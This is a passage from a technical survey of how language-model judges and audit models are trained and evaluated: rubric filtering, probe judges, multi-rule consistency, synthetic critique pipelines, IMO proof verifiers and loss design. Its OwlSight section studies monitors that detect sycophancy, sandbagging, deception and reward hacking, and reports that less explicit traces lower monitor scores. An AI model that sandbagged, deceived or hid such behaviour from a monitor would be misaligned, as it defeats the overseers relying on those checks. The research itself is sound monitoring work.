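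Even with better instructions, a rubric writer will produce some bad rubrics, so a judge also needs some way to avoid being misled by them. Kawabata and Sugawara measured how much harm a bad rubric does. Their judges chose the better of two answers to a question, and the test pairs were difficult because the worse answer had the more attractive style. GPT-5 graded the rubrics, and the researchers compared judges' accuracy with good and bad rubrics on 300 pairs that had both.

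| Judge | No rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

Both judges did worse with a bad rubric than with no rubric. Part of the gap follows from how "bad" was defined, because GPT-5 graded each rubric partly on how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. The losses are still large enough that using an unchecked rubric is risky.

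Their method, C2, produces training data from this effect. It needs pairs of answers with a known preference but no human-written rubrics. A model writes 16 rubrics for each pair, and the researchers measure how each rubric changes the judge's margin,

$$m = \log p(\text{correct choice}) - \log p(\text{wrong choice}).$$

A rubric is helpful if it raises the margin and leaves it above zero, and misleading if it lowers the margin and leaves it below zero. Suppose the judge gives the correct choice a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 is helpful, with a margin of 1.39, and one that lowers it to 0.3 is misleading, with a margin of −0.85. A rubric that lowers it to 0.55 is neither, because the judge still makes the right choice. For each pair, the researchers keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric.

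The rubrics serve as training data for two models, a rubric writer and a judge. The rubric writer is trained with DPO to prefer helpful rubrics over misleading ones. The judge is trained with GRPO to label a rubric helpful or misleading before choosing an answer, with separate rewards for the label and the choice. At inference, the judge discards any rubric it labels misleading and judges again without one.

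Across four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5% accuracy when trained with C2, compared with 74.7% when trained by GRPO on the same preferences without rubrics. C2's advantage was largest when most rubrics were bad. As the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. Leaving misleading rubrics out of training hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tested. The weaker Tulu3 model sometimes discarded useful rubrics. C2 also uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as a single judgment.

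C2 defines "helpful" by a rubric's effect on the judge, so a false criterion that happens to favour the right answer counts as helpful. Its tests involve choosing between answers, which leaves open whether a judge trained this way would reject a bad criterion while searching one trace for errors.

Even a sensible rubric can produce different verdicts when only its presentation changes. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to the prompt among the main failures of rubric-based judging, and its remedy includes locking the rubric. *Reliable to Expressive* cites evidence that stylistic changes alone can move one of a safety judge's error rates by up to 24 percentage points. It proposes training the judge on a fixed rubric first and then on increasingly varied ones, so that it learns to follow the criteria it receives instead of memorizing one template.

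### Small models as rubric judges

Checking every criterion with a large model is slow and expensive, especially when a policy produces thousands of traces during training. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters could check the criteria instead. Each test item contained a question, a response, one criterion and a label for whether the response met it.

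GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the study measures how well a small model reproduces GPT-4o's judgments. Members of the research team checked 600 decisions across 100 responses and agreed with GPT-4o 90.9% of the time after weighting. Most disagreements concerned softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. The check was limited for a dataset with 25,008 labels and covered only one of the two datasets.

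The researchers compared probes with models that wrote a yes-or-no verdict. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the verdict from a model's internal activations, leaving the model unchanged. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example contained a response, the whole rubric and GPT-4o's verdict on each criterion, without reasons. In the table, the general figures are weighted accuracy and the science figures are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

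| Judge | General, 1.7B | General, 8B | Science, 1.7B | Science, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict, no SFT | 0.518 | 0.888 | 0.443 | 0.609 |
| Written verdict, after SFT | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.708 | 0.642 |
| Probe, no SFT | 0.875 | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.864 |

SFT turned the 1.7B model from a poor judge into a fairly good one, but it helped the 8B model only slightly on science and made it worse on general questions. One possible reason is that the model was trained on whole rubrics but tested on one criterion at a time. The probes did well at both sizes. On science, a probe on the 1.7B model reached 0.805 with only 100 training questions. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues similarly found that a model's probability that a summary had flaws was more informative than its critiques.

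Training a policy on science questions with the 1.7B probe as the reward raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Using written verdicts from the 8B model instead raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. GPT-4o supplied the probe's labels and also graded the final policies, which could favour the probe. In a blind comparison, however, human raters preferred the trained policy's answer to the original's in 72 of 100 cases. The 8B probe was more accurate on fixed responses but produced a weaker policy (0.506), possibly because it gave many responses nearly the same high score, so GRPO had little difference in scores to learn from.

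These results suggest that a small model can apply a criterion with little compute once a larger model has labelled examples. But a probe returns only a number. If it gives the 16/64 trace a failing score on the first criterion, nobody can tell whether it detected the cancelled sixes.

### Long lists of rules

Putting the whole rubric in one prompt saves time but changes the verdicts. In November 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues compared judgments on single rules with judgments on a list containing the same rules, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. Their examples use 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published standards for how its models should behave.

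In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no major violations when it checked all 57 rules together. When the two verdicts differed, the one from the full list was almost always more lenient, and the inconsistency grew with the length of the list in every model tested. An audit model with the same problem would catch a smaller share of violations as its rubric got longer.

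Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but Liao and colleagues improved consistency by further training a judge and by rewriting the rules more clearly. A perfectly consistent judge could still be inaccurate, because it could make the same mistake in both settings.

Sanders and colleagues' keyword step partly avoids the problem, because the judge never checks all 250 or so items at once. With that step, longer rubrics raised detection in mathematics and chemical engineering, but not in coding.

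Checking every rule separately removes the influence of the rest of the list but makes false alarms accumulate. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time on each rule, and these errors are independent. If any violation means rejection, the chance that it rejects a sound response under 57 rules is

$$1 - 0.99^{57} \approx 0.44.$$

Vague rules make it harder to say which verdict is right. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* reports a test in which five models applied an adapted version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for the model, to 5,000 real-world scenarios. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. A judge trained on one model's reading of such a rule would learn that reading and be marked correct when tested against the same model's labels.

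## Synthetic feedback from stronger models and known outcomes

Developers can afford expert labels for a test set, but they now train on tens or hundreds of thousands of critiques, usually written by a language model called the teacher. An audit model trained by SFT copies the teacher's mistakes along with its skills, so developers compare the teacher's verdicts with something they know independently, such as the right answer, and discard critiques that conflict with it.

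### From sampled traces to training examples

A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The policy answers many questions, often several times each. *Critique to Verify* (2025) collects traces throughout a solver's reinforcement learning, which should capture the mistakes of both a weak solver and a stronger one.
2. **Critique.** The teacher reads each question and trace, and writes a critique and a verdict. Some developers also give it a reference solution.
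3. **Filter.** The developer discards critiques that fail a check.
4. **Balance.** The developer evens out approvals and rejections, so that the audit model doesn't learn to give the same verdict every time.
5. **Keep the rest.** The remaining questions, traces, critiques and verdicts become SFT examples.

Suppose a policy writes four traces. Two simplify 16/64, one by dividing by 16 and one by cancelling the sixes, and both reach 1/4. The other two simplify 13/39, one by dividing by 13 to get 1/3 and one by cancelling the threes to get 1/9. The teacher approves the first three traces and rejects the last. All four verdicts match the answer key, so all four critiques pass the filter, including the false approval of the trace that cancels the sixes. To balance the classes, the developer keeps the rejection and picks one of the three approvals at random, which gives the false approval a one-in-three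 chance of being kept.

### Agreement with the final answer

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used an answer filter to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solves a problem and criticizes each of its own steps along the way. A separate audit model could learn from the same kind of data.

The researchers sampled one trace for each of 10,000 mathematics problems and dropped the longest traces. GPT-5 then wrote a short justification and a score of 1 or 0 for every step. A program checked each final answer, and the researchers discarded any trace for which GPT-5's score on the last step didn't match the program's result. They also discarded any trace with a step that lacked a properly formatted critique. This left 5,056 traces, about half.

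This filter checks only the last score in each trace. On the 13/39 trace that ends in 1/9, a teacher could mark the wrong step as the error and still pass, as long as it scored the last step 0.

On the 16/64 trace, the filter can do harm by keeping a false critique and discarding a true one. A teacher that approves all three steps agrees with the program, so its critique stays in the data. A teacher that rejects step 2 and, following the strict convention of *Hard2Verify*, also rejects step 3 disagrees with the program, so the filter discards its critique. A critique that identifies the error stays in the data only if it marks step 2 wrong and step 3 right.

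After SFT, the model accepted 98.8% of its right answers but rejected only 11.4% of its wrong ones. On average across the five test sets, it marked 4% of answers wrong, although 27% were wrong. These figures exclude nearly half of its outputs because the researchers could not extract a final score from them. Class imbalance in the training data may explain part of the leniency. Xu and colleagues do not describe balancing the data, and most steps in a typical trace are correct, so most of the scores the model learned to reproduce were probably 1s.

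After reinforcement learning with a reward for verdicts that matched the answer check, the model rejected 42.6% of wrong answers and accepted 89.8% of right ones. Without that reward, reinforcement learning raised the rejection rate only to 21.2%.

An answer filter also leaves much of a teacher's bias in place, because two teachers can agree on every final answer and still disagree about the earlier steps. Xu and colleagues measured step-level accuracy with labels from GPT-5-mini and compared some of them with labels from Claude Opus 4.7. On the same competition problems, GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% of steps wrong and Claude marked 10.1%. An audit model trained on GPT-5-mini's labels would learn to object almost twice as often as one trained on Claude's.

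### Planted errors

Developers can also insert an error into a correct trace, so that they know where the error is and what is wrong without relying on a teacher's judgment. For example, a program could take a valid trace for 16/64 and change "divide the bottom by 16" to "divide the bottom by 14". But the program would cancel the sixes only if its author had thought of that mistake. Prometheus's training data, which includes weak answers that GPT-4 was instructed to write, has a similar limitation.

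Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested how well training on planted errors carries over to natural ones. They fine-tuned three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 sudoku. In a fifth of the training traces, they replaced one to four steps with wrong ones. They followed each wrong step with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the loss, as Saunders and colleagues had done with flawed answers.

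The researchers then cut off traces just after an error and checked whether the model recognized it. The natural errors came from versions of the same models trained only on correct traces.

| Model and task | Recognized planted errors | Recognized natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In multiplication, the planted errors closely resembled the natural ones, so a lack of realism doesn't explain the result there. When the researchers drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural ones, they reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on the context in which a model makes them, so a model can be trained on the right kinds of error and still miss them in its own work.

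A separate audit model might do better than a policy correcting itself, because it would not share all of the policy's tendencies. Even so, a high detection rate on planted errors is weak evidence that an audit model will catch natural ones.

### Feedback from the model itself

Researchers had already used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces human labelers in choosing the better of two answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2024) compared this method with human feedback. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024), the policy ranks its own answers, trains on the rankings and repeats the process. This removes the need for a stronger teacher, which matters for developers whose model is already among the strongest.

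A model that judges its own reasoning can reinforce its own mistakes. A policy that has learned to cancel matching digits may write the 16/64 trace and then, as judge, reward it. Training on that reward makes the policy more likely to cancel digits, and nothing in the loop corrects the error.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, trained a model on its own critiques but checked them against outside labels. Their method, Critic-RM, starts with pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B critiques each response ten times, giving it a score from 1 to 10 each time. The researchers keep a pair only if the better response has the higher average score.

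The researchers then refine the ten critiques in one of two ways. Either the model summarizes them, which favours points that several critiques share, or it rates each one from 1 to 10 and the researchers keep the top two. The model first trains mainly on writing critiques and then shifts towards predicting a reward from the response and its critique.

RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses. The version of Critic-RM that ranks critiques scored 90.5% on it, and the version that summarizes them scored 89.6%. A standard reward model trained on the same pairs scored 86.4%. CLoud, an earlier method that also trains on critiques, scored 87.6% when Yu and colleagues retrained it on the same pairs. Critic-RM did worse when they left out the filtering.

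The filter compares averages, so it can let false critiques through. If the better response averages 7 and the worse one averages 5, all twenty critiques move on to the next stage, including any that are wrong. The model that wrote the critiques then has to remove the wrong ones, and it may miss its own errors.

The outside labels also have limits. In the mathematics pairs that the researchers generated, the "better" response was the one with the right final answer. If the 16/64 trace were paired with a response that ends in 1/6, the trace would count as better, and critiques that praised it would help the pair pass the filter.

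### Agreement among samples in NVIDIA's olympiad system

When no answer key or preference label exists, a developer can sample several judgments of the same trace and keep the verdict only if they agree. This filters out occasional errors but not errors that the model makes every time. A teacher model that always accepts cancelling digits as valid will approve the 16/64 trace in every sample. Using the majority verdict instead can also discard a single correct objection.

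In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA system they built to write proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They relied heavily on agreement among its judges. When they read proofs on which the judges disagreed, the lowest score often reflected a real gap in the proof that the average didn't show.

Moshkov and colleagues started with 15,879 hard proof problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, wrote several proofs of each and revised unsuccessful ones up to three times using feedback from a verifier. The proofs were then scored 0, 0.5 or 1 in verification traces, and the reliability of those evaluations was judged in meta-verification traces. The researchers name no teacher other than DeepSeek-V4-Pro for these judgments.

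| Type of trace | Examples |
|---|---|
| Writing a proof | 58,543 |
| Refining a proof | 67,971 |
| Verifying a proof | 236,360 |
| Checking an evaluation (meta-verification) | 52,016 |
| Total | 414,890 |

The filters removed incomplete, empty and badly formatted outputs, and verification traces without a readable score. The researchers kept every valid verification trace with a score of 0.5 or 1 but only a sample of those with a score of 0, evidently because most of the proofs were poor. They don't describe checking the verdicts against expert grades or any other known outcome, so a well-formatted but mistaken verdict could enter the training set.

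**Proof search.** The system used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general model, one fine-tuned on these examples (the SFT model), and one trained from the general model by reinforcement learning to write proofs (the RL model). Together they wrote 384 proofs for each problem. The SFT and RL models each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it a 1. If no proof passed, the three models used the judges' critiques to revise up to 16 of the best ones, for at most eight rounds. When several proofs were available, the system judged each one 48 more times and submitted the one with the highest average score.

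The system scored 30 out of 42 points at IMO 2026, one above the gold-medal threshold, without external tools or a formal proof checker. Official graders gave full marks to four of the six proofs and one point each to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6. The system's own judges gave those two proofs a total of about four points, twice the official score. An independent jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 later scored them too high as well, which the researchers attribute to a blind spot that the models share.

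The unanimity rule limited the damage. No proof of Problem 3 or 6 passed all 16 judgments during the contest, so the system kept searching until time ran out and then submitted its best proofs.

**Tests of the judges.** Moshkov and colleagues compared several acceptance rules on 300 proofs from a development run. They counted a proof as correct if the jury of three outside models gave it full marks. The table converts their results into detection and false alarm rates.

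| Judges | Scores of 1 needed to accept | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 8 of 8 | 68.4% | 22.8% |
| RL model | 8 of 8 | 87.6% | 64.2% |
| SFT model | 8 of 8 | 95.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and SFT models (used at the IMO) | 16 of 16 | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| RL and SFT models | 14 of 16 | 83.0% | 59.4% |
| RL and SFT models | 12 of 16 | 74.6% | 30.9% |

The general model has the highest balanced F1, at 72.5, and the panel used at the IMO has the lowest, at 31.5. The researchers chose the strict panel because accepting a flawed proof can end the search for a good one, whereas a sound proof that the panel rejects stays in the pool for revision or submission. Using the same rule to filter training data would be wasteful, since it would discard four out of five sound proofs on a set like this one.

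The SFT model was the strictest single judge, but the verification examples it trained on may not be the only reason. The RL model also became much stricter than the general model, even though its training rewarded it only for writing proofs.

Agreement between different models was more informative than agreement within one model. The SFT model alone accepted eight flawed proofs. Adding the RL model's judgments removed six of them, while adding the general model's judgments removed only two.

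Of the 25 proofs that the full panel accepted, the jury gave full marks to 23. One of the other two lost a point for a minor formality. The second scored 0 because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. All three Nemotron models had given both proofs a 1 every time, 24 judgments in all, so no agreement rule could have caught the error. These rates may be too favourable, because the jury that defined "correct" had over-credited two of the IMO proofs.

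### Labels from controlled behaviour

For some behaviours, a developer can get labels by running an experiment on the policy instead of having a judge read its trace. Sycophancy, in which a model defers to someone's opinion against the evidence, is one such behaviour. A developer could ask a policy to simplify 16/64, then ask again with the remark "my professor is sure the answer is 1/6". If the policy answers 1/4 the first time and 1/6 the second, the remark probably changed its answer, so the developer can label the second trace sycophantic without interpreting it.

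*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used labels of this kind to train a monitor, an audit model that looks for particular behaviours. For sycophancy, the positive examples are traces in which the policy received a hint and followed it, and the negative examples are those in which it resisted the hint or received none. For sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the label depends on whether the researchers pressured the policy to do badly and on how it then performed.

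These two behaviours supply 3,260 of the 17,812 training examples. The other nine categories include deception, hallucination and privacy violations. For many of these categories, a model judge labelled the traces and people reviewed some of the labels.

OwlSight reads a task, a trace and a description of the behaviour to look for, which Yan and colleagues call a factor. A factor might be fine-grained, such as whether the professor's remark moved the policy towards 1/6, or coarse, such as whether the policy gave in to outside pressure. OwlSight returns the probability that the factor applies, with no written critique. It is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. It splits very long traces into overlapping windows and averages the two highest window scores, so evidence anywhere in the trace can count.

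The researchers score each monitor as 100 × *D*(1 − *F*), where *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false positive rate. Random guessing with a fair coin would score 25. The comparison models in the table are GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8-Flash, none fine-tuned for the task.

| Behaviour | OwlSight, fine | Best comparison model, fine | OwlSight, coarse | Best comparison model, coarse |
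|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 78.5 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 61.2 |
| Sandbagging | 96.8 | 95.6 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| Deception | 48.7 | 64.7 | 46.1 | 64.8 |
| Reward hacking | 18.0 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 |
| Average of all 11 categories | 69.6 | 68.3 | 66.8 | 55.1 |

OwlSight did well on the two behaviours with experimental labels, but this doesn't show that such labels are better. With fine-grained factors, it scored 93.0 on jailbreaks, where a judge supplied the labels, well above its score on sycophancy. The sycophancy score in the table also depends on a judge, because a model assigned the test labels by reading the traces.

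A separate test used experimental outcomes. OwlSight had the best score in 15 of 16 comparisons. Its own scores ranged from 49 to 100, both on sycophancy tests, and it scored about 53 on sandbagging. The scoring allows for the fact that a policy might have given the suggested answer anyway. Suppose a policy answers 1/6 in 50% of runs with the professor's remark and 20% without it. The remark then accounts for

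$$\frac{0.5 - 0.2}{0.5} = 60\%$$

of the 1/6 answers in the runs with the remark. A monitor that flags 60% of those traces gets full credit for detection, so a score of 100 doesn't mean that it flagged every trace that followed the hint.

An experimental label can also be correct when the trace contains no evidence for it, because a hint can change a policy's answer without leaving any sign in its written reasoning. A monitor trained on that label may learn an irrelevant pattern. When Yan and colleagues rewrote traces to make signs of the behaviour less explicit, OwlSight's average score fell from 69.6 to 63.5 with fine-grained factors and from 66.8 to 56.4 with coarse ones.

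### Critiques written with the answer in view

Critiquing is easier for a teacher that can see the reference solution, and *Critique to Verify* uses this to get critiques from a small model instead of an expensive one. But such a teacher might write that step 2 of the 13/39 trace is wrong "because the answer is 1/3". Although the verdict is right and passes an answer filter, the reason depends on the solution, which the audit model usually won't have. SFT on such critiques could teach the audit model to assert answers that it has not worked out.

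In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in a model that solves problems. They asked Qwen3-4B to solve 60 competition problems and gave it a full reference solution to each. Another model then looked for responses that took a necessary result from the reference without deriving or checking it.

| Problem set | Without reference | With reference | With reference, excluding borrowed results |
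|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.7% | 99.2% | 75.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.5% | 98.3% | 73.3% |

Nearly all of the apparent gain came from borrowing results from the reference solution. In one response, the model could not derive a count of 56 but accepted it because the reference solution contained it. A teacher model writing critiques could also accept results it cannot derive.

Telling the teacher to hide its source may not be enough. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) gave a teacher a rubric and told it not to refer to the criteria explicitly, but it still routinely went through them one by one in its reasoning trace. The researchers therefore excluded that trace, about 70% of the generated tokens, from the loss.

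Another option is to screen what the teacher passes on. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) concerns models that judge research proposals. The teacher can see how each proposal turned out, but an automated auditor rejects any guidance that would show the student outcomes such as citation counts.

Leaks can be uncommon. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) reports that at most 5% of teachers' responses leaked information that made a problem trivial for the student, and that the rate was lower when teachers had no reference. That test would miss a critique that leaks nothing but relies on a result the teacher never derived.

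Shen and colleagues also propose a method that could test critiques more directly. A model with access to the reference solution finds the first serious error in a failed attempt and rewrites only that step. The student then continues from the repaired step without seeing the reference. If the student reaches the right answer, the researchers use the diagnosis for training. Otherwise, they look for another error in the continuation. On the 13/39 trace, a repair that divides by 13 should lead the student to 1/3, which would support the critique of step 2. The method would skip the 16/64 trace because its answer is already right.

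## The supervised fine-tuning step

Each training example consists of an input *x* (the question, the trace and any rubric), a critique *c* written by a person or a teacher model, and a verdict *v*. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers must decide which tokens count toward the loss, whether the critique or the verdict comes first, and how to treat a score that is only slightly wrong.

### The loss and what it leaves out

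If the critique comes first, the SFT loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(c_t \mid x, c_{<t}) \;-\; \log \pi(v \mid x, c).$$

The first term covers the critique and the second covers the verdict, which is a single token if it is one digit. Developers mask the tokens of *x*, as Saunders and colleagues did, so those tokens add nothing to the loss.

Every unmasked token counts equally in the loss, so a one-token verdict after a 150-token critique has little influence, supplying one of 151 terms. A developer who cares mainly about the verdict can give its term more weight, but dropping the critique's terms is risky. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) first trained a judge on critiques and scores together, then on the scores alone. The judge still wrote a critique before each score, but it had trouble ending its critiques properly and sometimes wrote very long ones.

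### Critique first or verdict first

A language model writes from left to right, so each token can depend only on what comes before it. If the verdict comes first, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \pi(v \mid x) \;-\; \sum_t \log \pi(c_t \mid x, v, c_{<t}).$$

The model now gives its verdict before it writes the critique, so it has to spot the cancelled sixes while reading the trace, whereas a model that writes its critique first can try the same rule on 13/39 before it decides. Training on the critique may still help the verdict indirectly, because the same weights produce both. But if the model wrongly gives a sound trace 0, it will probably go on to describe an error that isn't there, because every training critique that follows a 0 describes an error.

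When only the score matters, putting the verdict first uses far fewer tokens, because the developer can stop the model once it gives the score. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model scored short continuations of text. Asking for the score before the explanation cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10, and the scores agreed better with human ratings.

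Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, also found that explanations could make judges less accurate. They tested four judges on pairs of responses with a known preference. Leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons when the judges gave numerical scores. But smaller judges often needed the explanation when they had to name the better response directly. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 on one benchmark fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

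Neither study trained its judges for the order it tested, but results from training are more favourable to critiques. Prometheus did worse when Kim and colleagues removed the written feedback from its training data, and Chiang and colleagues' best judge also wrote a critique first. Writing the critique first is probably better for errors that take several steps to check.

### Reading a graded score from token probabilities

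When the verdict is due, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. To get a rating, a developer can keep only the logits $z_k$ of the allowed ratings and turn them into probabilities, as *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) does:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The simplest way to get a single rating from the judge's probabilities is to take the most likely one. The alternative is the expected rating, $\hat{y} = \sum_k k\,P(k)$, where $P(k)$ is the probability the judge gives to rating $k$. This uses all the probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one trace a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the expected ratings are 7.4 and 5.4.

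Wang and colleagues found that the expected rating was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. One reason is that it breaks ties. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and no explanation, the most likely ratings tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs. The expected rating was higher for the better response in 69% of those ties.

If the model writes a critique first, the probabilities it assigns to each score depend on that critique. After writing that step 2 is invalid, it may put nearly all the probability on low scores, even if it would have approved the step in another sampled critique. Wang and colleagues found that writing an explanation narrowed the spread of ratings in every setting they measured. To recover the spread, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) samples several explanations with ratings and counts how often each rating occurs, which takes more compute.

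### Why a near miss costs as much as a large one

The SFT loss on a verdict is its cross-entropy, minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. It ignores how the model divides the remaining probability. Suppose the correct score is 1 on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model's probabilities | Cross-entropy | Expected score | Squared error of expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
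| 0.1 on 1, 0.9 on 2 | 2.30 | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 on 1, 0.9 on 5 | 2.30 | 4.6 | 12.96 |

The first model is nearly right and the second is badly wrong, but cross-entropy penalizes them equally because it treats the digits as unrelated labels. A model may have learned in earlier training that 2 is close to 1, but this loss does not reward it for using that knowledge. The problem arises only with graded scores, because a verdict of correct or incorrect cannot be nearly right.

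### TRACT

Chiang and colleagues' method, TRACT, adds a penalty for the distance between the expected score and the correct score *y*:

$$L = \lambda\left(\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,\pi(k \mid x, c) - y\right)^2 - \log \pi(c, y \mid x).$$

The second term is the usual SFT loss on the critique and score, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1 and used the 100,000 examples that Kim and colleagues had built for Prometheus.

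Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from critiques and scores written by GPT-4. It then writes a new critique for every training input, and the researchers replace its scores with GPT-4's. In the second stage, they start again from the model as it was before the first stage and train it on the new critiques with the same loss.

The second stage addresses a mismatch between the GPT-4 critiques the judge is trained on and the critiques it writes itself, which it has to read before scoring traces in use. On the training data, the first-stage model's scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.12 when it read GPT-4's critiques and 0.63 when it read its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with both the critiques used for training and the model's new ones.

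The table gives average Pearson correlations with the reference scores on four benchmarks, using Mistral-7B as the starting model.

| Loss on the score | Critiques in training | Score read as | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Most likely | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Most likely | 0.557 |
| Squared error | None | Expected | 0.623 |
| TRACT, first stage only | GPT-4's | Expected | 0.556 |
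| Cross-entropy | Model's own | Expected | 0.617 |
| TRACT, both stages | Model's own | Expected | 0.650 |

TRACT also beat Prometheus 2, which scored 0.591. But a judge trained on squared error that wrote no critiques reached 0.623, so much of TRACT's advantage over ordinary SFT can be achieved without critiques. These scores are averages over four benchmarks. TRACT's correlation was 0.931 on the benchmark built in the same way as its training data, but only between 0.518 and 0.593 on the other three.

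The value of the second stage seems to depend on the starting model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated both stages in *REAL*. On a Mistral model, the second stage raised the average correlation from 0.556 to 0.632, close to the original result. On the newer Qwen3-8B, it raised the correlation only from 0.619 to 0.631.

TRACT also has a weakness that score correlations may not reveal. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it treats every critique the first-stage model writes for the second stage as correct. If the first-stage model praises the 16/64 trace but the original score is the lowest possible, the second stage trains the new model to write the praise and then give the low score. This training could still improve the scores, but an audit model also needs critiques that are true and agree with its verdicts.

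### A target spread around the expert's rating

Another remedy keeps cross-entropy but replaces the single correct digit with a distribution centred on the expert's rating *r*:

$$q(k) = \frac{e^{-(k-r)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-(j-r)^2/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad L = -\sum_k q(k)\log P(k).$$

This is a bell curve restricted to the allowed digits, and $\sigma$ sets its width. For a rating of 3 on the digits 0 to 9 and an illustrative $\sigma$ of 1, the target assigns a probability of about 0.40 to 3, 0.24 each to 2 and 4, and 0.05 each to 1 and 5. The other digits together get about 0.01.

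| Model's probabilities | Expected rating | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the target | 3.0 | 1.42 |
| Same shape, centred on 4 | 4.0 | 1.92 |
| Same shape, centred on 8 | 7.9 | 13.86 |
| 0.49 on 0, 0.49 on 6, the rest shared equally | 3.0 | 5.94 |

The loss is now much smaller for a near miss than for a large one. The last row shows why the expected rating alone is a poor training target. If the correct rating is 3, a model that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 6 has a squared error of zero, because its expected rating is 3, even though it gives 3 no probability. Under the spread target, its loss would be infinite. The model in the table puts 2% on the other digits, so its loss is finite but still large.

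The spread also allows for uncertainty in the expert's rating, since an expert who gives a 3 might have given a 2 or a 4 on another day. The spread can vary between items. *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (2025) bases it on the variance of each image's human ratings. *Bringing Multimodal Large Language Models to Infrared-Visible Image Fusion Quality Assessment* (2026) widens it when an image's scores on separate criteria differ.

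At either end of the scale, the bell curve loses one side. With a rating of 0 and a spread of 1, the target's expected rating is about 0.52, so a model that matches the target perfectly rates the item too high. Both image studies adjust the target so that its expected value matches the human rating. At exactly 0, this requires putting all the weight on 0, which removes the spread.

### A judge trained on a few hundred expert ratings

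*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) applied the spread target to arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Its judge rates critiques written by people or other models and does not write its own, so its task is closer to checking an audit model's output than to auditing a trace.

**The dataset.** The ratings come from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) introduced it with 951 rated critiques. By August 2026 it had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Many of the questions the texts discuss have no agreed answer, so the experts rate how well a critique challenges a text instead of deciding which side is right. They give each critique an overall rating from 0 to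 1 and separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and clarity.

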